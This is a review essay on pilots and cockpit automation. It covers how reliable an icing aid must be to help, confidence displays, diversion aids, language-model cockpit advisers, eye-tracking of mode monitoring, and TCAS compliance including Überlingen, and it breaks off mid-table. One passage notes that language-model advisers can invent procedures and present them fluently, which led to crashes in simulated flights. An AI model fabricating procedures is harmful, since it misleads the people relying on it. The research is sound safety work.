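In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for handling in-flight icing with 27 commercial pilots. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice would cause in the airframe or the controls, which gave pilots some evidence to check the aid against. The aid was right 70% of the time.

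Pilots stalled in 30.00% of encounters without the aid, 18.08% when it gave accurate information, and 88.89% when the information was inaccurate.

These figures allow us to calculate how reliable the aid would have to be to do more good than harm. Accurate information lowers the chance of a stall by about 12 percentage points, and inaccurate information raises it by about 59. One error therefore costs as much as five correct answers save. If *p* is the share of encounters in which the aid is right, pilots do as well with it as without it when

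18.08*p* + 88.89(1 − *p*) = 30.00

which gives *p* = 0.83. Below about 83%, the aid causes more stalls than it prevents.

| How often the aid is right | Expected share of encounters ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| 70% (as in the experiment) | 39% |
| 83% | 30% (same as no aid) |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 19% |

At the experiment's 70% reliability, the aid was therefore worse than no aid. An engineer who measured only how often the program identified the ice correctly would have missed this, because the harm depends on what pilots do with a wrong answer.

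The 83% break-even point is not a general threshold for cockpit aids. It comes from a few pilots who each flew many approaches, and it assumes they would respond the same way to a more reliable aid. They would probably trust such an aid more, but wrong information already led to a stall in nearly nine encounters out of ten, so greater trust could not raise that rate much. Even if wrong information always led to a stall, the break-even point would rise only to about 85%. Greater trust could also lower it, if pilots acted faster on correct information.

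A more serious problem is that real errors may not be spread evenly. A program trained or tuned on common icing conditions is most likely to fail in unusual ones. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. An aid that is right 95% of the time overall could still fall below break-even in unusual icing, when pilots need it most.

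Wrong information also did more harm on the command display than on the status display, possibly because a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to choose a response and may then notice that the symptoms don't fit. Sarter and Schroeder suggested command displays for emergencies that need an immediate response, and status displays where there is more time or where a wrong action would be very dangerous. An icing stall is both urgent and dangerous to get wrong, so their advice does not settle which display to use for the problem they studied.

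### Showing how sure the aid is

Pilots who know only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell when it is wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether more information would help them decide when to rely on it. The aid was based on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, so research on machine-learning advisers for pilots dates back to at least 2006. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence in its current assessment.

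The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. This last result matters because a pilot who follows bad advice may still have time to notice that the aircraft's condition is getting worse.

The break-even calculation helps explain how the display could turn a harmful aid into a useful one without making it more accurate. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of its high-confidence assessments and 45% of its low-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each, so that it is right 70% of the time overall. Pilots who used every assessment would stall in about 39% of encounters, as before. If they could see the aid's confidence, and flew as if they had no aid when it was low, they would stall in about 26%.

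But the displayed confidence has to be accurate. A machine-learning system can report high confidence in a wrong answer, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and the high figure would then give the pilot one more reason to follow bad advice. Pilots may also not want the extra task of weighing that figure. When researchers showed professional pilots prototypes of a diversion aid in the early 2020s, the pilots wanted guaranteed trustworthiness and did not want to work out how far to trust the system during an emergency.

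McGuirl and Sarter did not replicate the earlier finding that command displays are at a disadvantage. That finding may have been a chance difference between two groups of nine, or it may depend on which pilots are tested, since instructors practise stall recovery more than most. The evidence that wrong information does harm is much stronger than the evidence that recommendations are worse than reports.

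### Diversion aids and language models

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, returned to Layton and colleagues' question of whether a computer should propose an answer or help pilots reach their own. They tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all first officers, in a simulated A320 with an aid on a tablet. One version ranked the surrounding airports after an emergency and recommended up to three. Another made no recommendations but ran throughout the flight, highlighting possible problems such as a wet runway. Some pilots had both functions, and others had only a table of airports.

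Each pilot handled three diversions. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the aid recommended Paris, which the researchers expected pilots to accept. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca, the closest airport, although pilots consulted beforehand had said they would prefer Faro or a return to Tenerife.

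In the last diversion scenario, the aid gave bad advice. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for other Hamburg-bound flights diverting there too. The researchers based the scenario on a real event in which Hanover had filled up.

In the Hamburg scenario, 31 of the 32 pilots looked beyond the aid's ranking and considered airports they had picked out themselves, for example by sorting the table or looking for places they knew. Three of the pilots who were given recommendations then settled on the recommended airport because none of their own choices satisfied them, much as some of the pilots in 1994 had returned to the eastern route. Others edited the aid's criteria, sometimes until it recommended the airport they already favoured, and took the result as confirmation. In those cases the aid was no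 longer an independent check, because the pilots had adjusted it to match their own choice.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. But the Hamburg scenario is flawed as a test of automation bias, because when pilots asked what their company preferred, the experimenters answered that it would like Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. A pilot who then chose Hanover may have been following the company, not the aid. The comparison with pilots who had no recommendations helps, but with only about eight pilots per version, it could detect only a very large effect. The aid also scored airports with a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not with machine learning.

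Researchers have also used large language models to advise pilots in simulated cockpits. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an adviser that reads the state of a simulated aircraft, looks up passages in its manuals and procedures, and displays recommendations in a window beside the instruments. Professional pilots took part in an initial evaluation of whether the recommendations were relevant. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its guidance to the pilot's mental workload. Eight pilots, with backgrounds from recreational flying to military helicopters, used it in virtual reality to prepare an aircraft for flight. The researchers compared the adaptive guidance with a baseline and a random version.

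Measures of relevance and workload do not show whether pilots would reject a wrong recommendation. A pilot might find an adviser helpful and undemanding because it removes the need to think about the answer. The icing experiments instead measured what happened to the aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder also included a group without the aid and deliberately gave the other pilots some wrong information. An evaluation of a language-model adviser would need both features. A language model's errors may be harder to spot, because it can invent a procedure and present it as fluently as a real one. In simulated flights, such inventions have led to fatal crashes.

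### Regulators

In 2024 EASA and the FAA each published a document on how to approve machine learning in aviation. EASA's concept paper sorts systems by how much they take over from people. Its lowest level separates aids that improve perception or understanding from aids that help a person choose an action, much like the distinction between status and command displays. At the next level, the system and the person work as a team, and the system can carry out some decisions itself. The FAA's roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The second kind is much harder to approve because its behaviour can change after testing. The FAA also advises against describing AI as if it were a person.

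The icing results suggest that pilots' responses to an aid's mistakes are a better guide to its safety than its category, though the categories are still useful. Of two equally accurate aids in the same category, one could improve pilots' performance and the other worsen it if the first aid's errors were easier to notice. A regulator could find out whether an aid helps only by testing it with pilots.

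### How writers on AI use the cockpit evidence

Writers on the safety of AI in other fields often use aviation as a precedent. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, argue that medicine should treat AI as a "digital copilot", not an autopilot. They propose that doctors regularly practise without AI and train in simulations where it fails.

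They base their case on accidents and the loss of manual skills, and make little use of the experiments. Some details are wrong or too simple. They write that four passengers died when Asiana Flight 214 crashed in San Francisco in 2013, but three did. They also contrast language models with older cockpit automation, which they say was designed with clear limits and standard alerts for when it reached them. That is true of automatic landing systems, which have certified limits for crosswind, but not of cockpit automation in general. The autopilots on Eastern 401 and China Airlines 006 gave their crews no such alert.

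The "digital copilot" comparison is also doubtful because a second opinion does not always make a decision safer. The Ames studies never established how much even a human second pilot reduces automation bias, and in the icing experiment pilots did far worse with a wrong second opinion than with none. The experiments give some support to the proposal to practise with an AI that fails, since training about automation bias helped students, though not airline crews.

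The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments that drew on more than 100 experts, cites aviation in a short passage on automation bias. The cockpit research supports the general point that trained professionals are subject to this bias, but it gives much less support to any estimate of how often people will follow bad advice from general-purpose AI. Pilots in the icing simulator could feel the aircraft shake, and those in the Ames experiments had gauges that contradicted the false message. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no such evidence at hand and would then have to look elsewhere to notice an error.

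## Where pilots look, 1999 to 2026

The 1998 Ames experiment did not show whether the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had looked at its gauges. Similarly, Sarter and Woods could not tell whether pilots who were wrong about the mode had misread the flight mode annunciator (FMA) or never looked at it. From 1999, several research teams addressed this by recording pilots' eye movements in simulators of highly automated airliners.

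### From eye movements to viewing time

An eye-tracker uses cameras, mounted around the instrument panel or built into glasses, to estimate dozens of times a second where a pilot is looking. The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jumps to another. People take in visual detail during these rests, called fixations, but not during the jumps. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as the speed scale, the map or the FMA, and add up the fixation time in each to get its share of the pilot's viewing time.

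The percentage of time a pilot spends looking at an instrument doesn't show when the pilot looked. Suppose one pilot looks at the altimeter for one second in every ten, while another watches it for a minute and then ignores it for nine. Both give it 10% of their time, but the second could miss a change for nine minutes. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the FAA, counts this lack of timing information among the main weaknesses of the research. Researchers can capture timing by checking whether a pilot looked at a display within a set time after it changed, or by measuring how long the pilot went without looking at each area. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, call the second measure neglect latency.

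The main limit of eye tracking is that pilots can look at something without noticing it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe several ways in which looking and noticing differ. Pilots may keep their eyes on the instruments while their minds wander or while they listen to a complicated radio call. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the viewers who were following the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Pilots can also notice something without looking directly at it, such as a fast-moving altitude scale seen from the corner of the eye.

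A recorded look is therefore weak evidence that the pilot was aware of something, but a missing look is better evidence that the pilot was unaware of it, at least for small text like the FMA's, which is hard to read without looking straight at it. Even then, the eye tracker has to be accurate. The FMA is a thin strip close to the attitude display, which pilots generally look at much more, and a small calibration error could cause a look at one to be recorded as a look at the other. Mumaw and colleagues ask whether researchers should be more cautious about assigning fixations to such small areas.

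### Twenty pilots from San Francisco to Los Angeles

The first two studies were small. Hüttig and colleagues (1999) found that the pilot flying in an Airbus A340 simulator looked at the flight mode annunciator (FMA) 4.7% of the time. In 2001 Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had been showing. As Sarter recounts, the pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well. They could often say that some mode was engaged, but not which one.

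The largest early study was a joint project of Boeing, NASA Ames and the University of Illinois. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the design, and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens published the full results in 2007. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion, with an experimenter in the other pilot's seat. A controller changed the runway, an altitude restriction and the cruise altitude, and at one point took the aircraft off its programmed route, so that the pilot had to keep resetting the automation. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

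The researchers also planted faults. Three times, they replaced the correct mode on the FMA with one that made no sense at that stage of the flight and left it there for several minutes, while the aircraft flew as before. During the approach to Los Angeles, they made the glideslope indication disappear, as Sarter and Woods had done in their 737 experiment.

Another trap involved no false text. When a pilot entered the new cruise altitude, the autopilot switched to VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the aircraft level. The aircraft had to be in VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the computed path, to descend on time. A pilot who did not take an extra step to return to VNAV PTH would fly past the point where the descent should begin.

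| Event | Pilots recorded looking at the mode | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| False pitch mode in the climb | 11 | 0 |
| False pitch mode early in the descent | 10 | 1 |
| False autothrottle mode later in the descent | 10 | 0 |
| VNAV ALT in cruise | 9 of the 16 who left it engaged | 4 of 20 changed it in time |

Sarter's report gives no count for the vanished glideslope.

In the first three rows, pilots looked at a false mode 31 times and remarked on it once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either did not take it in or did not understand the modes well enough to see that it was wrong. Some pilots may also have noticed but thought the simulator had a glitch. The aircraft was unaffected, and the altimeter and speed scale were correct, so a pilot who trusted those and ignored the FMA came to no harm. The results are therefore weak evidence of danger, but they show that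 a pilot can look at a wrong mode without saying anything, which only eye-tracking could have established.

VNAV ALT is a better test because the FMA was right and the mode mattered. Nine pilots looked at the label for a mode that would keep them level and did not act. The other seven either did not look or had missing eye data for that period. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised and could not explain it. Telling the nine pilots to look at the FMA more often would not have helped. They needed to know how VNAV ALT differs from VNAV PTH, or to have a display that showed more plainly that the aircraft would not descend.

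This is also not a clear case of automation bias. The pilots did not follow a wrong message, and the automation had displayed what it was doing. Some may have assumed that the aircraft would start descending by itself because it normally did, which is close to an omission error. But a pilot who did not know the difference between the two modes would have done the same.

### Mode changes without a look

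The pilots on the 747-400 spent 2.5% of their time on the FMA, against 25% on the navigation display. Their looks at it lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the main display. When a mode changes on this aircraft, a green box surrounds the new text for ten seconds. Mumaw and colleagues report how often the pilots still had not looked at it after 20 seconds:

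| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

The green box seems to have had little effect. The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the FMA, at 0.40 seconds a look, which is about one look every 16 seconds. If they had looked at random times, about 29% of mode changes would have gone 20 seconds without a look, and the pilots did no better. This is a rough calculation from averages, but other evidence points the same way. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, Dill and Young recorded ten airline crews on more than 230 simulated approaches at NASA's Langley Research Center. These pilots looked at the FMA much more often, every 9.5 seconds for the pilot flying and every 4.1 seconds for the pilot monitoring. Yet they looked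 at it slightly less within five seconds of a mode change than at other times.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) asked how crews keep track of modes if they look at the FMA so little. Six crews flew from Amsterdam to London twice in a simulator with Boeing 737NG displays, swapping roles for the second flight. The modes changed 521 times over the twelve flights, and the researchers had usable eye data for 418 of the changes. Pilots had not looked at 40% of those within 20 seconds. The result did not differ significantly between changes made by the pilot and changes made by the automation.

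The airline's policy was for pilots to see a mode change on the FMA, check it and then call it out. The crews made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot spoke before looking. These pilots presumably knew what to say because they had just pressed the button, or because they expected the aircraft to capture an altitude about then. Crews used several such methods to keep track of what the automation was doing, and relied little on the FMA.

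These methods work as long as the automation does what the pilot expects, but the callout no longer checks that it did. A pilot who presses a button and announces the mode it should produce will say the same words if the button did not register or if he pressed the wrong one. The other pilot hears the expected callout and has less reason to look. An observer or instructor would also be satisfied, so airlines that count callouts to measure monitoring may not be measuring it.

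One pilot's failure to check a mode change matters less if the other pilot checks it. In Björklund's flights, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the pilot monitoring checked 65%. If they checked independently, both would miss the same change about 15% of the time (0.44 × 0.35), compared with 44% and 35% for each pilot alone.

### Both pilots on the same instruments

Most eye-tracking studies recorded one pilot at a time, so they could not test whether crews divide the monitoring between them. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, put eye-tracking glasses on both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines. Each crew flew four busy arrivals into London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator, two with the autopilot and two by hand. The pilots swapped roles so that each flew once and monitored once in both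 modes. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival, before the aircraft lined up with the runway.

| Average seconds of viewing, out of 375 | By hand | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude display, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

Jarvis found that when the autopilot took over, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. This is unsurprising for the pilot flying, who has to watch the attitude display when flying by hand. Jarvis was more interested in the pilot monitoring, who also paid less attention to navigation in manual flight, when the pilot flying had hardly any time for it. Jarvis called this parallel monitoring, and suggested that in some accidents that investigators had blamed on inadequate monitoring,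 both pilots may have been monitoring, but in the same places.

Jarvis explained the shift with a model in which people look at a display more when it is conspicuous, when they expect it to show something new and when that information is valuable, and less when looking takes effort. Switching on the autopilot does not make the attitude display less conspicuous or harder to look at. So pilots must expect less from it or value it less, because they have learned over thousands of hours that it rarely shows a surprise while the autopilot is working. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises pilots to watch the instruments as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis thought this unrealistic, because pilots would have to constantly resist a habit that every uneventful flight strengthens.

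We can't tell from Jarvis's totals how often both pilots were looking at the same instrument at once. On autopilot, their overlap on the attitude display could have been anywhere from zero to about 40 seconds. The two pilots spent a combined 88 seconds on that display, so neither was looking at it for at least 287 of the 375 seconds. That may not be a problem, because a crew that glanced at it every few seconds would catch a slow roll early. A crew that left a single gap of two minutes might not, and Jarvis did not report how long the gaps were.

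"Parallel" is also too strong a word for manual flight. The pilot monitoring still looked at the navigation display for twice as long as the pilot flying did, so the crew was dividing the work to some extent.

Sarter summarises a 2013 study by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, that has the best examples of what can happen when pilots are not watching the right instrument. Eleven crews flew go-arounds in Boeing 777 and Airbus A330 simulators. During one, the pilot flying concentrated for 22 seconds on levelling off at the right altitude, and the aircraft strayed from its heading. The pilot monitoring did not notice because he was looking back and forth between the flaps and the speed. In another, the pilot flying climbed through his assigned altitude of 2,500 feet while he was busy setting targets on the autopilot's control panel. His colleague was watching the altitude and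 called out that they were passing 3,000, but the call did not help.

### Following the guidance or checking the flight path

A flight director is a form of automation that shows pilots flying by hand how to pitch and bank, using guidance on the attitude display. In *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tested how this guidance changes where pilots look. Ten captains and ten first officers, all volunteers qualified on the A320, flew approaches to Toulouse in a full-flight simulator with the autopilot off throughout. They had the flight director and autothrust on one approach, only the flight director on another, and neither on a third.

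With both autothrust and the flight director on, the pilots flying looked mostly at the attitude display, where the flight director's guidance appears. Without autothrust, they looked more at the speed and the engines. Without the flight director, they looked less at the attitude display and more at the heading and the scales that show how far the aircraft is from its path, because they no longer had guidance to follow. The pilots monitoring looked at much the same things on all three approaches.

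This habit resembles automation bias, but the guidance was correct, and the pilots flew better with it. Without either system, they strayed further from the path, five of the twenty had to abandon the approach, and they rated their workload at 86, compared with 24 when they had both. Mercier and colleagues thought the habit could put pilots at risk if the guidance were wrong, but they did not test this.

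In a study that Sarter describes, Reynal and colleagues (2017) put ten pilots on a 737 approach that was bound to become unstable. The five who continued had looked longer at the attitude display and its guidance, while the five who gave up the approach had looked more at the navigation display before doing so. The guidance may have held the attention of the pilots who continued. But they could also have decided to land first, then looked at the guidance because they needed it to land.

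### Faults without an alert

Dill and Young came closest to recording an omission error as it happened. On 27 of their flights, another aircraft converged on the crew's path and appeared on the navigation display, but no alert sounded. On 13 of those flights, neither pilot remarked on the conflict as it developed, and on six of the 13, nobody mentioned it at all. At least one pilot was looking at the navigation display about 27% of the time, for three and a half to four seconds at a time, so the crews had not neglected it.

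Dill and Young thought the crews expected an alert for anything abnormal. If so, the crews were treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the traffic was safe. But they may not have looked at the other aircraft's symbol, since the eye-tracker recorded only looks at the display as a whole, or they may have seen it and assumed it was part of the exercise. Detection also varied with the situation, with nearly every crew speaking up when the other aircraft converged early and almost none when it cut across quickly near the end.

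In a smaller experiment with six A320 crews, by van Dijk and colleagues (2011), the speeds shown on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly diverged without any alert. According to Sarter, pilots who spent more time checking their colleague's display discovered the fault sooner. With six crews this is only suggestive, but researchers have rarely linked a particular check to the discovery of a particular unannounced fault.

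### How often should a pilot look?

Moray argued that a missed signal proves complacency only if the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have. This objection applies to most of these results. An ideal monitor does not watch any instrument constantly, because each look at one takes time from the others.

A simple model shows what the ideal depends on. Let *c* be the cost of one look at the FMA, λ the number of unannounced mode errors per hour, and *h* the harm done by each hour that an error goes unseen. A pilot who looks every *T* hours pays *c*/*T* per hour for looking. An error begins, on average, halfway between two looks, so it lasts *T*/2 before the pilot sees it. The total cost per hour is

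*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

and it is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). If errors become a hundred times rarer, the ideal interval becomes ten times longer. If they become four times as harmful, it halves.

If the best interval between looks were 30 seconds, a pilot who followed it exactly would still fail to see a third of mode changes within 20 seconds. The 747-400 pilots missed about the same share. We could call them complacent only if we knew that the best interval was shorter.

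One reply is that a good monitor would look when a change is expected, rather than at even intervals. A pilot who has just selected a mode knows when the FMA will change, and a look at that moment takes less than half a second and could reveal that the pilot pressed the wrong button. The missed looks at 34% of selected modes are therefore harder to excuse than those at automatic changes. But this argument relies on what seems sensible and doesn't supply the calculated standard Moray asked for.

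No cockpit study described here meets his test, because the eye-tracking teams measured how often pilots looked without working out how often they should have. Mumaw and colleagues found no agreement on what a skilled scan of the whole flight deck looks like. Sarter reached a similar conclusion four years later, after reviewing the research and consulting twelve pilots, trainers and designers. Dehais and colleagues (2017) came closest by measuring neglect latency in twelve crews during a go-around. Some pilots left an important instrument for more than 30 seconds, with no overall effect on how well they flew.

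Planted faults make it harder to set a standard for how often pilots should check. Three false modes in an hour would justify frequent checks, so a pilot whose habits are ideal for airline flying could look careless in the simulator.

Moray's objection and complacency both concern how often people look, so neither applies to the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left it engaged. They failed to understand what they saw, which is the best-documented failure in this research.

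The missing standard has become a practical problem because engineers want cockpits to respond to pilots' gaze. Schwerd and Schulte (2024), in *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance*, explored alerts that depend on what the pilot has looked at and what the system is doing. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a program that could tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring with 97% accuracy, mainly from how much each looked at a tracking task. It is much easier to recognise who is flying than who has understood the display. An alert for a neglected instrument also needs a limit on how long a pilot can go without looking at it, and it would not have triggered for the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT.

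## Collision-avoidance commands and pilots who do not follow them, 1993 to 2026

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), the crew has to spend the next few seconds getting out of the way, whereas a pilot who doubts a fire message or a suggested route can usually take that time to check it. Airlines therefore train pilots to obey RAs at once, but radar recordings show that many respond weakly, late or not at all.

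### How TCAS chooses an instruction

Once a second, TCAS sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) explain that TCAS calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the delay of the reply, then divides it by the closing speed to get the time left until the two are closest. For two jets eight nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that time is 32 seconds.

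When too little time is left, the software compares a climb with a descent. For each, it assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of *g* and then holds 1,500 feet a minute, while the other aircraft continues in a straight line. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough, which is often only to level off. TCAS never recommends a turn, because its antenna does not measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

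The height a level aircraft gains or loses before the closest point is

*h* = *v*(*T* − *d* − *v*/2*a*)

where *T* is the warning time, *d* the pilot's delay, *a* the acceleration and *v* the vertical speed. With 25 seconds' warning, the standard response moves the aircraft about 460 feet. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react gets about 335 feet, and one who reacts on time but at half the rate gets 240.

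If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps that direction and the other reverses.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude. They pass about 460 feet apart if one crew obeys its resolution advisory (RA) and the other does nothing, and 920 feet apart if both obey. But if one crew obeys and the other flies against its RA, both aircraft go the same way and may gain no separation. If both crews flew against their RAs, the aircraft would again move apart. Manoeuvring against an RA therefore becomes more dangerous as other pilots obey theirs more reliably.

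A crew may have good reasons to follow its own plan, since TCAS cannot detect terrain, storms, a controller's instructions or an aircraft without a working transponder. But the crew does not know which command TCAS has just given the other pilots, and that command can matter more than anything the crew can see through the window.

### Parallel approaches in a simulator

In a 1993 survey, taken in the first years of TCAS service, pilots reported intentionally not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7% of cases (cited in Pritchett and Hansman, 1997, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*).

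Pritchett and Hansman tested active airline pilots in a part-task simulator at MIT. Each pilot flew an approach in cloud while another aircraft, approaching a nearby parallel runway, veered towards the pilot's aircraft. When a modified TCAS displayed an escape manoeuvre, the pilots failed to reach the commanded vertical speed in 40% of cases (155 of 382). Those who did not follow the manoeuvre came dangerously close to the other aircraft more often.

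Two thirds of the pilots reacted within the five seconds that TCAS allows, so slow reactions did not explain the result. Many pilots turned away from the intruder, and they were less likely to complete the commanded climb or descent, perhaps because they thought the turn was enough. On approaches where the pilots saw no TCAS guidance, only 25% did what TCAS would have commanded, so the commands did not match their instincts. With a better traffic display, which showed where the other aircraft should have been, pilots followed the commands less often and had more near misses.

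To find out how people judge such a threat, Pritchett and Hansman ran another experiment, which had no alerting system. Only two of its 19 participants were airline pilots, and eleven were students who could not fly. Participants tended to react when the other aircraft was about 1,350 feet to the side, however fast it was closing, whereas TCAS bases its alerts on the time left before a possible collision. When the other aircraft closed quickly, participants reacted too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to work in 42% of cases.

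Another experiment tested twelve participants, none of them airline crew, with a display that sometimes showed the rule behind the alert. When it did, they reacted closer to the moment of the alert, although the effect was statistically reliable only for alerts that used the simpler of two rules. The researchers suggested that pilots comply more readily when they can see the reason for an alert, but noted that such a display may be impossible when the rule is complicated.

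The 40% figure should not serve as a general rate, because closely spaced parallel approaches bring aircraft nearer to each other than any other phase of flight, and TCAS was not designed for them. The experiments are more useful as evidence about how pilots check commands. Pritchett and Hansman argued that a pilot who evaluates a command before obeying treats it as one more piece of information, which takes time even if the pilot ends up agreeing. Counting only the pilots who disobey therefore misses those who check a command and then follow it.

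### Japan, 2001

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets were on converging paths south-west of Tokyo. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 flying to Okinawa, was climbing when a controller told its crew to descend. TCAS then commanded a climb in the 747 and a descent in the other aircraft, a DC-10. The DC-10 crew followed the TCAS command, but the 747 captain kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

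According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the captain thought he had too little thrust to climb and might stall. A supervisor tried to send the 747 back up but called it "957", a flight that was not in the area. The captain then pushed the nose down harder, and the aircraft missed each other. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) recorded that the manoeuvre injured 88 passengers and 12 crew on the 747. Fullbrook (2002) put the gap at 10 metres, though other accounts of the official findings give 20 to 60 metres vertically and over 100 metres horizontally.

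The captain's worry about thrust was understandable, and TCAS could not determine how quickly his engines would respond. But he considered only his own aircraft. Continuing down was safe only if the DC-10 did not descend too, and TCAS had just instructed its crew to descend.

### Überlingen, 2002

Seventeen months later the same conflict of instructions killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Swiss air navigation company responsible for them had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. Flight recorder times reported by Learmount, together with Kuchar and Drumm's account, give this order of events:

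| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tu-154 to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend; the 757 crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tu-154 crew acknowledges it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tu-154 to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Tu-154 crew noticed the RA. One of them said it was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They had already begun to descend, and the controller's repeated instruction may have confirmed their choice.

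TCAS can reverse its instructions when a manoeuvre is not working, but in this case it did not. The Tu-154 had the lower transponder address, so any reversal had to come from its unit. That unit kept calculating what would happen if the Tu-154 climbed, and the result was satisfactory until the last few seconds. The software could not account for the fact that the pilots were descending. If the 757 had had priority, another rule would still have blocked a reversal, because the aircraft were never the required 100 feet apart vertically.

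German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS, and the instructions that authorities, manufacturers and airlines based on them, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", as quoted by Aviation Safety Network. It would therefore be unfair to say that the Tu-154 crew simply broke the rules. Japan's investigators had already concluded from the 2001 case that an RA should take precedence over a controller's instructions, and the Germans made a similar recommendation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

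Crews now have to disengage the autopilot and promptly follow a resolution advisory (RA), even when a controller tells them otherwise, according to *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. US guidance, however, lets pilots disregard an RA if they think following it would be unsafe, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear.

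Engineers also changed the software. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had found ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its RA, no reversal came, and a collision or near miss followed. It estimated that Europe had more than fifty such events a year and could expect a collision from them every four years. Its researchers proposed dropping the 100-foot rule and having TCAS check whether the aircraft is moving as instructed. With those changes, reversals would have occurred at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, has improved reversal logic.

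A reversal can make up for one crew's mistake, but only if the crew that obeyed its RA changes direction in time. In a later incident described in *Loss of Separation*, a Finnair crew who could see the other aircraft kept descending despite an RA to climb. The other crew had correctly followed an RA to descend and then received a reversal to climb.

### What radar recordings show

Aircraft transmit their resolution advisories (RAs) to ground radar stations, so researchers can compare each instruction with what the aircraft did. Kuchar and Drumm reported on climb RAs issued around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 US encounters that began with an RA to climb or descend. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode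 selection*, studied a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of Europe. They examined 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, most of them instructions to level off, and scored pilots' compliance in two ways.

| Data | What counted as following | Followed | Too weak or slow | No response | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
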